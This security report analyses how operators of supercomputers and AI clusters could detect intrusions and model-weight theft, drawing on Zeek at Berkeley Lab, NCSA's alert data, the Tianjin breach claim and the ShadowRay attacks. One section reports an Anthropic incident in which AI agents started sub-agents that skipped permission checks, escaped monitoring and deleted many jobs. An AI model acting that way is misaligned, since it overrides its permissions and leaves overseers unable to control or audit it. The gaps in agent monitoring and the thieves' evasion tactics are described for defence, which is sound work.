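INSIGHT-HPC monitors a cluster for faults using temperatures, fan speeds, power draw and Slurm's job records. Kadel and colleagues tested it on 79 days of data from the REPACSS cluster, with 29 failures that operators had recorded and 140 faults that the researchers injected. It found about 82% of the faults, and about 91% of its alerts were correct. The test didn't measure how well it would find an intruder. Copying a checkpoint to a node's local disk needs little power and no GPU work, so the node's temperatures and power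 draw might look normal throughout the theft.

Some design choices that suit fault-finding could make intrusions harder for a SOC to detect. INSIGHT-HPC leaves very short stretches of work out of its workload profiles because they contain too few readings, so it might leave out the checkpoint read, which lasts just over three minutes. It also uses Slurm's records to discount changes that a job would normally cause. This removes false alarms for an operator looking for a failing fan, but it could also hide an intruder who runs a valid job from a stolen account.

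INSIGHT-HPC compares each node in a multi-node job with the others and flags any that diverge from the group. Applied to storage records, the same comparison could flag a node that opens 512 shards while the other nodes in its job open four each. It would not help with the interactive read, because that job has only one node.

### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

Missing records hampered Anthropic's investigation of an incident caused by its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's report, describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use, and its automated offline monitoring, which reviews agent activity after the fact, did not cover it either. Old instructions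 caused the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks and were also outside the monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. A scheduler's accounting records normally show which account cancelled a job, but if an agent runs under an employee's account, its actions are recorded as the employee's. The scheduler also doesn't record the reasoning behind those actions.

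According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks. When it published its risk report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a later Anthropic post, says the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its frontier models. The monitoring may still cover only a sample of that activity. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the risk report gives sampling rates of 25% for impactful actions by agents in common coding tools and 0.2% for other internal traffic that involves tools.

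People notice when many jobs disappear. If one of those sub-agents had read a checkpoint instead, every shard would still have been in place the next morning, and the storage log might have been the only sign of the read.

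## Finding a data theft among large transfers: Berkeley Lab and the Tianjin claim

A storage log can show that an account opened every shard of a checkpoint, but not whether the data then left the cluster. Evidence of that comes from the network boundary, which huge transfers cross all day at a research site. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, has dealt with this problem for decades. Vern Paxson wrote a network monitor called Bro there in the 1990s as a graduate student. Its developers later renamed it Zeek, and Berkeley Lab counts it among the world's most popular open-source security monitoring platforms. Zeek reads a copy of the traffic, reconstructs each connection and logs the addresses, times and byte counts, plus details of the content where it can read them.

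### Fifty sensors on one link

When the laboratory's internet link grew to 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a single copy of Zeek could handle only about a hundredth of that traffic. The security team found no commercial product that matched its existing monitoring at that speed, so it built its own system, which went online in January 2015, according to Berkeley Lab (2015). *100G Intrusion Detection* (Stoffer, Sharma and Krous, 2015) describes the design.

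Optical taps on the fibres send a copy of all traffic to the monitoring system. The scientists' traffic doesn't pass through the monitor, so the monitor can't slow it down or interrupt it by crashing. A specialised switch gathers the copies from all the links and distributes them over five servers, each taking up to 10 Gbit/s. The network card in each server divides its share among ten Zeek processes, called workers, for a total of 50.

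The switch has to divide the traffic by connection, because a worker that received only every fiftieth packet could not analyze the connection. It computes a number from the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol, and uses it to choose the output. The number is the same when sender and receiver swap places, so both directions of a connection reach the same worker.

Dividing the traffic among workers can hide an attack made up of many small connections. When an intruder tries thousands of machines in turn, each worker receives only a fraction of the attempts, which may look harmless on their own. The workers therefore exchange partial results while they run, and a manager process collects their logs.

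Despite the report's title, the five servers had a theoretical capacity of 50 Gbit/s. That was enough for the laboratory's traffic, which was 2–3 Gbit/s sustained and peaked at about 24. Worker processes used about 20% of their processor time and missed about 0.05% of packets on average and 3–4% at the worst moments. The hardware cost less than $400,000. Eight years later, BCNET's *Zeeking at 100 Gigabits* (2023), slides from British Columbia's research network, still described commercial monitoring at 100 Gbit/s as well beyond most universities' budgets.

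### Counting a transfer without inspecting it

A single very fast connection defeats this arrangement, because all of its packets go to the same worker. Mellander pointed out the problem in slides from 2011 and suggested that a site might decide such a connection is uninteresting and stop analysing it. He also asked how much anyone could learn from an encrypted SSH session.

Berkeley Lab adopted this idea under the name shunting. A few connections account for most of the bytes on a research network. When Zeek identifies one of them as a bulk transfer, it tells the switch to stop sending it the data packets but keep sending the control packets that open and close the connection. *100G Monitoring at LBNL* (Stoffer, 2015) gives cutoffs of 128 MB for web and SSH traffic and 2 MB for GridFTP, a tool that scientists use for large transfers. Over the period plotted in the paper, shunting cut the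 traffic that Zeek had to analyse from around 10 Gbit/s to about 1 Gbit/s.

Zeek can still log how long the transfer lasted and how large it was. TCP, the protocol under most of these transfers, numbers the bytes it sends, so Zeek can calculate the size from the first and last numbers. But the numbering restarts after about 4.3 GB, so those two numbers aren't enough to measure larger transfers. A site that wants to measure terabyte transfers reliably needs a second count, for example from its routers' flow records.

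The laboratory described the shunted connections as presenting no security risk, but a thief's copy of a 4 GB checkpoint shard would also be shunted. The defender loses little by skipping its contents if the thief encrypted the transfer, and if not, Zeek still inspects the beginning, where a web request normally includes the file name. The danger is that analysts start to assume shunted connections are harmless and stop reading their log entries.

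Shunting no longer needs a programmable switch. A newer Zeek plugin discards a shunted connection's packets at the sensor's network card and reports how many bytes and packets the connection carried, which supplies the missing count. Corelight's *Shunting with Zeek* (2026) describes how to run the plugin across a group of sensors, though this required Zeek's development version at the time. The paper also warns of problems with jumbo frames, the oversized packets that fast transfers often use.

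Other sites monitor in much the same way. CERN copies traffic from the internet firewall, the gateway to the accelerator network, the name servers and the guest Wi-Fi to one group of Zeek servers (Martelli, Stancu and Valsan, 2026, *CERN Networking Mirroring and Distribution Setup for Zeek*). Berkeley Lab has taps between its internal networks as well as at the border, and keeps flow records and system logs alongside Zeek's. *Operationalizing Zeek Deployments* (Welcher and Sharma, 2025) lists the ability to reconstruct events among the lab's goals. ESnet, the network that connects US national laboratories, has been upgrading links to 400 Gbit/s.

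### The Science DMZ

A demilitarised zone, or DMZ, is a network segment between an organisation's internal network and the internet. Dart, Rotman and colleagues (2013), in *The Science DMZ*, describe a version for large scientific transfers, which avoids sending them through a firewall. Their reason is that TCP interprets a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. They cite a formula for the resulting speed limit:

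throughput ≤ (segment size ÷ round-trip time) × 1 ÷ √(loss rate)

In 2012 a failing part in an ESnet router dropped one packet in 22,000. For 9,000-byte segments and a 50-millisecond round trip, the formula gives a maximum speed of about 210 Mbit/s per connection, or 2% of a 10 Gbit/s link. For a one-millisecond round trip, as between two machines on a campus, the maximum is above 10 Gbit/s, so nobody would notice the fault.

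Firewalls can cause the same kind of loss. Many divide the work among several slower processors, which suits an office with thousands of small connections, but a single fast server sends data in bursts that overflow the firewall's memory. The US weather and ocean agency NOAA tried to fetch about 170 TB of forecasts from NERSC, Berkeley Lab's supercomputing centre, through a server behind its firewall, and received 1–2 MB per second. With a dedicated transfer node outside the firewall, it reached about 395 MB per second. At those speeds, the full transfer would take 2.7 to 5.4 years through the firewall and five days outside it.

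In a Science DMZ, the transfer nodes are close to the border router, apart from the office network. Dart and colleagues argue that this need not be less secure, because the nodes have no e-mail programs or document editors for an attacker to exploit. An administrator would normally let a transfer through a firewall by entering the permitted addresses and port numbers, and a router can enforce the same list without the firewall's delay. They want an intrusion detection system with or without a firewall. ESnet's *The Science DMZ Architecture and Security* calls the design accepted best practice, and Berkeley Lab's *Medical Science DMZ* extends it to medical data, with added physical and administrative safeguards.

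This is a good argument about break-ins, but it doesn't cover theft by someone with a valid login. At a supercomputing centre the transfer nodes mount the parallel file system directly, so a thief with a stolen account can move data out by the same fast route as the researcher. The list of permitted addresses helps only if it is short, and it doesn't help at all at a site that allows transfers to anywhere.

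The separation does make monitoring easier. If policy requires every large transfer to go through a few dedicated nodes, a compute node or login node that sends 50 GB straight to the internet is suspicious whatever the content. An AI developer could enforce this policy at the router and then closely examine only the transfer nodes.

### What encrypted traffic still shows

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its destination address. NERSC's transfers to the computing centre at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, are frequent and expected, but a terabyte sent to a server that nobody at the site has ever contacted needs an explanation. A careful thief can make the destination look familiar by renting storage from a cloud provider that the victim also uses, because the connection generally identifies the provider and not the customer.

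A transfer's size can be informative even when the transfer is not unusually large. Copying the 512-file checkpoint from the earlier example without repackaging it creates 512 outgoing transfers of about 4 GB each, which an analyst can match against file sizes in the storage system. Packing the shards into one archive or splitting them differently removes the match, though the total stays at about 2 TB.

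Timing can link transfers at the network boundary to reads in the storage log. If the transfers begin a minute after a node finishes reading the shards, the two events are probably related. A thief can hide the link by waiting a week, but must then keep a 2 TB copy somewhere in the meantime, which defenders could also find.

To identify the account behind a flow record, the analyst has to join it to the login or scheduler records, as with the storage log. But many clusters route their nodes' internet traffic through a shared external address. If the site doesn't record which node was using that address at the time, the analyst can trace a flow record from the border only to the cluster as a whole.

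### Volume thresholds at a site that moves petabytes

Stoffer puts Berkeley Lab's average traffic in 2015 at 3–5 Gbit/s in both directions combined, which amounts to 32–54 TB a day, or 1–1.6 PB a month. A 2 TB checkpoint would have been about 5% of one day's traffic. The network carried 2 TB in 11 minutes during one of the 25 Gbit/s spikes.

If the laboratory raised an alert whenever a machine sent more than 1 TB to one outside address in a day, NOAA's transfer, at 34 TB a day, would have triggered it. So would a nuclear physics project that Dart and colleagues describe, which moved 40 TB between NERSC and Oak Ridge in less than three days. To avoid both alerts, the limit would have to be above 34 TB, and a thief could then send out 17 copies of the checkpoint every day without triggering an alert.

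A separate limit for each destination works better. Oak Ridge can have a high limit, based on past traffic, and an address with no history can have a low one, perhaps 50 GB. Each new collaboration then triggers an alert, which is a burden at a laboratory with more than 10,000 visiting scientists a year. A cluster that trains models for one company has far fewer outside partners, so the same rule should produce fewer false alarms there. An operator can also cap the transfer rate, as Anthropic does for outbound traffic, instead of only raising alerts.

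A thief can stay under a per-destination limit by sending data to many destinations. Defenders can counter this by adding up outbound traffic by source, over weeks as well as hours. If the thief also controls many machines inside the site, that stops working, and defenders can rely only on the site's total.

Some thefts are too small to detect from traffic volume. Haslam (2026), in *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*, reports a suspected breach of Fugaku, which the research institute Riken operates. The personal data of more than 4,000 users may have been stolen. Even at a generous 10 kB per person, that is about 40 MB. The article's title mentions unauthorised software on the system, which is a better clue than the traffic.

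### The Tianjin claim

On 4 February 2026 a user called airborneshark1 offered data from China's National Supercomputing Center for sale on a criminal forum. SpyCloud's *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) traces the data to the centre in Tianjin, and the seller claimed to have more than 10 PB. An account named FlamingChina, apparently the same seller, posted samples on Telegram two days later. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* covered the story for CNN in April, but CNN could not verify where the data came from.

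The samples look real to the people who have examined them. Marc Hofer, who writes the blog NetAskari, judged the files genuine in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*. They included screenshots of internal directories, user credentials, physics simulations and a 2025 test report, marked secret for ten years, on bunker-busting munitions. SpyCloud found a user manual for a system named "HPC1" and folders of work on stealth aircraft. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told CNN that the files were exactly what he would expect from such a centre.

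But the samples came to only a few gigabytes. Five gigabytes would be one two-millionth of the claimed total. The samples are decent evidence that someone had access to files from the centre, but they give almost no indication of how much that person took.

The rest of the story comes from someone who claimed to be FlamingChina, the alleged thief, in a Telegram conversation that Hofer recounts in NetAskari's *NSCC hack*. This person said the intruder got in through a compromised VPN domain controller, a server that manages accounts for remote access, and that a botnet, a network of machines under the intruder's control, then took the data out in pieces over about six months and stored it. Hofer saw a screenshot of the botnet's storage that showed roughly the claimed amount, but warned that this was not irrefutable proof.

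He had already doubted the 10 PB figure. In his first article, he thought somebody would eventually have noticed constant extraction on that scale, and he suspected that an insider had helped. Cary found the account easier to believe, because sending small amounts of data to many servers attracts less attention than sending a large amount to one.

PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes the malware archivist vx-underground, who had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that the cheapest storage for 10 PB would cost about $43,000 a month. Storing the data on a botnet would avoid that cost, but with 100 GB of spare space on each machine, a single copy would take 100,000 machines, and more if some were likely to go offline.

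Reports of the asking price conflict, which doesn't help the seller's credibility either. SpyCloud reports 10 units of the cryptocurrency Monero for the full dataset, which it converts to about $320. Hofer reports $3,000 just to see the list of contents, and CNN's sources mention hundreds of thousands of dollars for everything. SpyCloud may have given the value of one Monero instead of ten, which would bring its figure close to Hofer's, though the two would still disagree on what the money bought. According to the aviation site Fliegerfaust (2026), nobody had published file manifests, evidence of bandwidth or an official acknowledgement by April. The centre's notices page did not mention a breach on 10 April.

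### Five gigabits a second for six months

The claimed theft of ten petabytes over six months averages 5.1 Gbit/s, or 55 TB a day.

A theft at this rate, roughly 5 Gbit/s, would use about 5% of the capacity of a 100 Gbit/s link, but it would be large compared with actual traffic. Berkeley Lab's traffic averaged 3–5 Gbit/s in 2015, so the theft would have at least doubled it. Tianjin may well be busier, but none of the published accounts gives its normal traffic. CNN reports that the centre has more than 6,000 clients, and the theft is equivalent to each of them downloading an extra 9 GB every day. If clients routinely download simulation results of that size, the theft might only double the normal volume. If most of them leave their results at the centre and download summaries, it would be many times the normal volume.

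Limits on how much data could go to any single destination would have failed because the theft, spread over 100,000 machines, comes to about 0.5 GB per machine per day, less than an ordinary user might download. The number of machines would have been easier to spot. A centre with thousands of client organisations has no obvious reason to send data to 100,000 addresses, and any flow record system can count the addresses.

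Scientific transfers come in bursts, with quiet hours between them. A steady 5 Gbit/s would also have filled those quiet hours, raising the lowest point of each night's graph even if the peaks looked normal. The intruder could have hidden the transfers in working hours, but moving the same amount in 50 hours a week would have required 17 Gbit/s.

Reading the data at 5.1 Gbit/s, or about 0.6 GB per second, would have put little strain on the centre's storage, because that rate is small for a parallel file system. The files the intruder read would have been a better clue. Hofer thinks that 10 PB might be most of what the centre stored. Taking that much means opening files that belong to thousands of unrelated clients, many of them untouched for years. No client's own job does that, but an administrator's backup does, so an intruder with a backup account might have gone unnoticed.

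Defenders would have far less time to detect a checkpoint theft. At the same 5.1 Gbit/s, a 2 TB transfer would finish in 53 minutes, before a nightly minimum or a monthly total could reveal it. Only checks that run within minutes, such as a limit on transfers to unfamiliar destinations or an alert on the storage read, would be fast enough.

The centre could probably confirm or rule out the claimed volume, because network operators commonly record how many bytes each router port sends and often keep those totals for a year or more. If the seller's account is true and the six months ended before the sale began, the extraction had started by early August 2025, and the centre's outbound traffic should have been about 1.7 PB higher in each of those months.

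## Alerts and incidents at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications

Organisations rarely publish what their monitors recorded during an intrusion, but the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois has let researchers study its alerts and internal incident reports. This work goes back at least to *Analysis of security data from a large computing organization* (Sharma, Kalbarczyk and colleagues, 2011). A related study, *Analysis of Credential Stealing Attacks in an Open Networked Environment*, covers five years of stolen logins across 5,000 machines.

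*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has the largest dataset. It combines 115.6 million alerts from NCSA's Zeek sensors, recorded between April 2018 and July 2022, with reports on 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022. Eleven of those attacks happened while the alerts were being recorded.

### How NCSA found its intrusions

Attackers most often got in with stolen logins, as in the European intrusions of 2020. The reports give a start and a discovery time for 96 attacks, and NCSA discovered 63 of them (66%) on the day they began. Before 2011, discovery sometimes took more than 300 days. NCSA then improved its logging and monitoring, hired more security staff and introduced two-factor authentication, and since 2011 it has found almost every known attack within a day. Yang and colleagues caution that these changes may not be the cause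 of the faster detection. The reports also leave out any intrusion that nobody noticed, so the true delays may be longer.

Understanding an attack took much longer than finding it. For the 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates, the investigation lasted 53 days on average and 253 at most. About two thirds of the attacks with named investigators needed at least two members of NCSA's nine-person security team. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m. and on Mondays. The team reviews automated notices during business hours, and NCSA keeps a help desk open around the clock for emergencies.

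Zeek's network alerts led to the discovery of seven of the eleven recent attacks. Account owners reported two, and other people or tools found the remaining two. Eleven cases are too few to estimate a reliable miss rate, and the dataset excludes alerts from software on the machines. In all four missed attacks, the intruder used a stolen account for activity that was barely visible from the network, such as taking meeting notes or sending a few phishing e-mails. One of these intruders installed cryptocurrency mining software. NCSA then wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught an internal user mining Bitcoin.

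Intruders who set off many alerts were easier to catch. At 03:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server through an account that had no password, and downloaded three files two minutes later. The break-in raised no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server began scanning outside machines, and the server had set off 1,100 alerts by the time an analyst cut it off at 07:11. The attacker's address had also scanned NCSA on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert. Yang and colleagues note that the attack could have been difficult to detect if the intruder had stayed quiet after getting in.

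### The false-alarm calculation

Those five early alerts look important only in hindsight. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argued that false alarms are what limits an intrusion detection system, because intrusions are so rare. The probability that an alert is real depends on the detection rate D, the false-alarm rate F and the share B of events that are malicious:

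P(intrusion | alert) = (D × B) ÷ (D × B + F × (1 − B))

If a cluster records a million events a day, ten of them malicious, a detector that catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones would produce about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones. Only about 1% of the alerts would be real, and checking them all at five minutes each would take about 84 hours of work a day.

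Catching all ten malicious events would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would raise it to about 50%.

Of the 14.4 million alerts at NCSA between December 2020 and July 2022, Yang and colleagues could tie 1,114 to successful attacks. That is about one in 13,000, far below 1%. Even this ratio overstates the monitors' performance, because the database attack accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114. Of the other two attacks, one produced 12 alerts and the other, the Bitcoin mining, produced a single alert on a day with almost 25,000 others.

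Few of the remaining alerts were mistakes. About 27% recorded real attempts that failed, nearly all of them scans. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule worked correctly but the activity had an innocent explanation. For example, firms hired to test NCSA's defences set off 2.7 million alerts. The researchers could not explain the other 24%. The address with the most active days, 573, belonged to a scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

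An automatic blocking system handled 45% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Many of these were routine messages, such as reports that a sensor had failed to write a log. The team did not have to investigate every alert, but it had to know which ones it could ignore.

### Scoring a sequence of alerts

Analysts usually become confident by combining several weak clues. *Credential wars* (Krous and Sharma, 2011) describes an investigation that began with an alert about a machine downloading source code from an unusual site. Flow records showed an SSH connection from outside at almost the same time, but not whether the login had succeeded. The system log showed that it had, and that the user had never logged in from that address before. Investigators then found traces of an exploit in the user's files and learned that the attacker had replaced the SSH server program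 with one that stored passwords.

In *Preemptive Intrusion Detection* (2015), Cao, Badger and colleagues tried to automate this reasoning with a program called AttackTagger. They used 116 NCSA incidents from 2008 to 2013, all of which staff had discovered only after the attacker misused the system. AttackTagger turns each user's log entries into a sequence of events and labels the user benign, suspicious or malicious after each event. A suspicious user can continue under closer monitoring, while the centre should disconnect a malicious one.

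The program chooses the states with small rules called factor functions, each of which returns 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. It multiplies each result by a weight, adds them up, and picks the sequence of states with the highest score. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a 2008 incident in which an intruder logged in, downloaded source code and caused the SSH server to restart. Three of the rules are:

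- a user who downloads source code is suspicious;
- a user who restarts the SSH server is benign, since administrators do this for maintenance;
- a user who was already suspicious and restarts the SSH server is malicious.

With every weight set to 1, the main candidates score as follows.

| State after download | State after restart | Download rule | Maintenance rule | Suspicious restart rule | Score |
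|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suspicious | Benign | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Suspicious | Malicious | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last two tie, so these three rules can't decide between them with equal weights. Doubling the weight of the third rule would give the malicious sequence a score of 3, and adding more rules could also break the tie. The researchers wrote the full program's 65 rules by hand from the 2008–2009 incidents and left all the weights equal. An AI developer could add a rule that a suspicious account becomes malicious if it opens every shard of a checkpoint from one node.

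The researchers tested AttackTagger on the incidents from 2010 to 2013. It flagged 46 of 62 malicious users (74%), 41 of them before the attacker's final step, such as installing a backdoor. The best conventional classifier in the comparison found 27% of the malicious users. AttackTagger also flagged 19 of 1,253 supposedly benign users, and NCSA confirmed that six of these had behaved maliciously without anyone noticing.

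The evidence for early detection is limited because raw logs were available for only five of the 65 test incidents. For the others, the researchers took the events from reports that analysts had written afterwards, when they already knew which events mattered. In the five incidents with real timestamps, AttackTagger detected one attack 59 seconds into an hour-long incident and another about halfway through, but classified the other three only at the last event. Most of the 16 incidents it missed had only one or two recorded events or involved a kind of event that no rule covered.

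Malicious users were also far more common in the test, at 62 of 1,315 or nearly 5%, than they usually are at NCSA. The center has more than 17,000 active users, and on most days few if any of them are intruders. If the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, as it did in the test after subtracting the six confirmed cases, that would be about 170 innocent people. The false positive rate might be lower in practice, because the benign users in the test had all been caught up in an incident. Even so, an operator shouldn't let such a program disconnect accounts without a human check.

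Researchers have kept developing the method. *Security Testbed for Preempting* (2024) draws on more than 200 NCSA incidents and describes a trial against a real ransomware family. Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer (2025), in *Dynamic Factor Graphs for Attack Preemption*, report that the most serious alerts tend to arrive late in an attack, but that sequences of two to four alerts are enough for detection. They add a "preemptive" state between suspicious and malicious. They also plan to use checkpoints to limit the disruption to running jobs when the system responds to an attack.

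### Alert fatigue

Most of the evidence on how analysts cope with so many alerts comes from interviews. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers from different industries. According to Yang and colleagues, the participants complained about the volume of unfiltered alerts but, surprisingly, not about false positives. This is probably because most of the alerts that analysts call false positives are benign triggers, as a later study of 20 SOC members found.

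*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, lists the shortcuts that overloaded analysts take. They suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity and rely too much on their tools' scores. Each shortcut can hide an attack. In the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, for example, the security tools raised alerts but the security operations center failed to act on them.

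These studies make it plausible that fatigue causes missed attacks, but interviews with 18 or 20 people can't establish how often. NCSA's data don't show this either. NCSA discovers more incidents during working hours, but that could be because fewer people are on duty at night. Measuring the effect of fatigue properly would require planting known attacks in analysts' queues and comparing how many they catch on quiet and busy days.

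### Language models as triage assistants

A language model can read the evidence behind every alert without tiring, but the evaluations published in 2026 show that it can also discard real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model received each alert with up to 25 of the underlying events, plus details such as the user's role and usual working hours. The tests included harmless surprises, such as a service launch and a reorganisation. The model cut false positives from about 33 a day to about three.

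But 59 of the alerts came with evidence of an actual attack, and the model closed 21 to 31 of them, depending on the run. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detector had caught from the analysts' queue, and the share of all attacks still visible to an analyst fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. These mistakes would also be hard to notice in practice. More than half of the alerts in this test were real, whereas an analyst at NCSA who checked a random thousand closed alerts would probably find no attacks, even if the model had closed some.

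*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five existing approaches, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts. The one with the best balance of errors missed 40.4% of the attacks. The paper's own system, AIDA, missed 3.1%, and about 95% of the alerts it classed as attacks were real. The people who built AIDA ran this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

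AIDA's results imply about 12 false alarms among roughly 1,020 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, NCSA's 13,800 remaining alerts a day would produce about 160 false alarms. Nine people could check that many, though hardly any of the alerts AIDA flagged would be real. At 11 cents per alert, running AIDA on all 13,800 would cost about $1,500 a day.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on two public datasets. On one, GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. On the other, Claude recognised four of five attacks and 27 of 30 false positives. Five attacks are too few to estimate reliably how often a model would miss one, and the models may have seen the datasets in training. Newer models may do better on all these tests. For now, the safest use is to let a model rank alerts and summarise the evidence, and to have a person or a fixed rule decide whether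 to close anything that involves model weights.

### An open centre and a closed AI lab

In *Cyber cowboys* (Jewett, 2014), Randy Butler, then NCSA's cybersecurity director, said that academic computing centres "don't deal in money or government secrets". Yang and colleagues, however, describe some closed network segments at NCSA for healthcare and government work. NCSA differs from an AI lab mostly in its open segments, which accept connections from researchers anywhere in the world. A login from an unfamiliar country is ordinary there. It would be much stronger evidence of an intrusion at a company that trains its own models, because the company knows who its employees are and can require them to use managed laptops.

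The center's supercomputers and AI clusters are more alike. According to 2025 slides by Cao and colleagues, commercial clouds isolate their customers from one another, while supercomputer users share file systems and GPU drivers and routinely run code they have modified. The slides list data theft among attackers' main aims. This description also largely fits clusters used by many AI researchers. Attacks are rare in both places, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts.

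NCSA's alerts provide less evidence about large internal copies. Services permitted to trigger certain alerts, including some services that move a lot of data, accounted for only 260 of its seven million benign triggers. In an AI cluster, an alert rule based on data volume would make this category much larger.

The biggest difference between NCSA and an AI developer's cluster may be the attackers. Cao and colleagues assumed in 2015 that attackers came from outside, and Krous and Sharma found no sign of an actual insider in the credential thefts they studied. An AI developer also has to worry about employees with legitimate access to the weights, and about state hackers who have no reason to scan 250 machines or mine cryptocurrency. Four of the eleven recent attacks at NCSA got past the network alerts, and the people behind them were probably less careful than someone trying to steal a model's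 weights.

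## ShadowRay: hijacked Ray clusters and unauthorised jobs

ShadowRay, a campaign against AI clusters that became public in March 2024, didn't require the stolen logins that attackers at NCSA most often used. The intruders sent their jobs to Ray, a program that distributes work on these clusters, and Ray ran them without checking who had sent them.

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines. A programmer marks the functions that can run separately, and Ray sends each one to a machine with a free processor or GPU and collects the results. Teams use it to train, tune and serve models. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as users. Ray often runs inside a larger cluster, where Slurm or Kubernetes gives it a set of nodes and Ray divides them among its own jobs.

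### A job interface without a login

Ray's dashboard is a web page that shows a cluster's machines, jobs and logs. The service behind it also accepts new jobs, and a job can be any command. In 2023, the security company Bishop Fox (2023) and two other parties between them reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was that the job service had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the cluster.

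Anyscale deliberately left Ray without a built-in login. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the network around the cluster has to keep strangers out. It also feared that users would trust a built-in login too much and neglect to isolate their clusters, but it promised to add one later as an extra layer. Ray's *Security*, the maintainers' guidance for operators, adds that Ray doesn't isolate the jobs in one cluster from each other, so workloads that must be isolated need separate clusters.

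The argument is coherent, since a framework for running code can't distinguish an experiment from malware, but it depends on operators knowing about the danger, and many didn't. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running applications, found that Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged people to expose the dashboard on every network interface. Industry experts it spoke to had not heard of the job interface.

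The disagreement also made the flaw harder to find, because the public catalogue of vulnerabilities marks it as disputed and many scanning tools skip disputed entries. Google's vulnerability database, OSV, did not list the flaw when Oligo looked in 2024. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* now lists it as disputed, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

### What Oligo found in March 2024

Oligo reported hundreds of compromised clusters containing thousands of servers. Much of its evidence came from the job histories on the victims' dashboards. The histories showed intruders installing cryptocurrency miners, as others had on European supercomputers in 2020, and copying files of password hashes. The intruders also opened reverse shells, connections from the victim's machine to the intruder's that let the intruder run commands on the victim's machine. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining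 pool, a group of miners who share work and rewards.

The machines also held readable credentials for production databases, private SSH keys, and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. Some of the Hugging Face tokens would have let an intruder replace a company's published models. Oligo established that these secrets were accessible, but not that anyone had used them. It also listed model theft as a possibility but described no case of it.

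Oligo inferred that the same attackers had targeted the compromised clusters, because the clusters had similarities, and that the attackers probably belonged to an established group, because of the scale. It estimated that the computing power that might have been compromised was worth almost a billion dollars. The most expensive GPU machine on Amazon's cloud then cost $858,480 a year, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. The estimate is based on the hardware the intruders could have used, so it is a poor guide to what they earned.

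The oldest reverse shell in a victim's job history dated from 5 September 2023, more than two months before the flaw became public. The intruders had therefore gone unnoticed on at least one cluster for more than six months. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, also gives September 2023 as the start of the campaign, but it cites Oligo for the date, so it isn't independent confirmation.

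Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported a much lower count of 315 exposed hosts in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). The two figures may be compatible, because a cluster normally has one dashboard but many servers. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool for checking whether a cluster was exposed.

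### The second campaign

In November 2025, Oligo found new attackers using the same flaw. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a group that kept its software on the code-hosting site GitLab. After Oligo reported the account, GitLab removed it on 5 November, and the group reappeared on GitHub five days later. GitHub blocked the group on 17 November, but it had a new account within two hours.

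Once inside, the attackers used Ray's own scheduling to start their software on every node. This lateral movement needs no SSH session between nodes, so it would not appear in the login records that would have helped in 2020. One victim's cluster had thousands of nodes and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. Another server had access to a 240 GB archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers took database credentials, but describe the theft of models only as a possibility.

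The attackers tried to avoid notice. Their software measured the cluster's resources and took about 60% of them, leaving enough for the owner's work. They named the miners after ordinary system processes and sent the mining traffic encrypted over the port that secure websites use. But they also killed rival miners and sometimes the victim's own workloads, which an owner might well notice.

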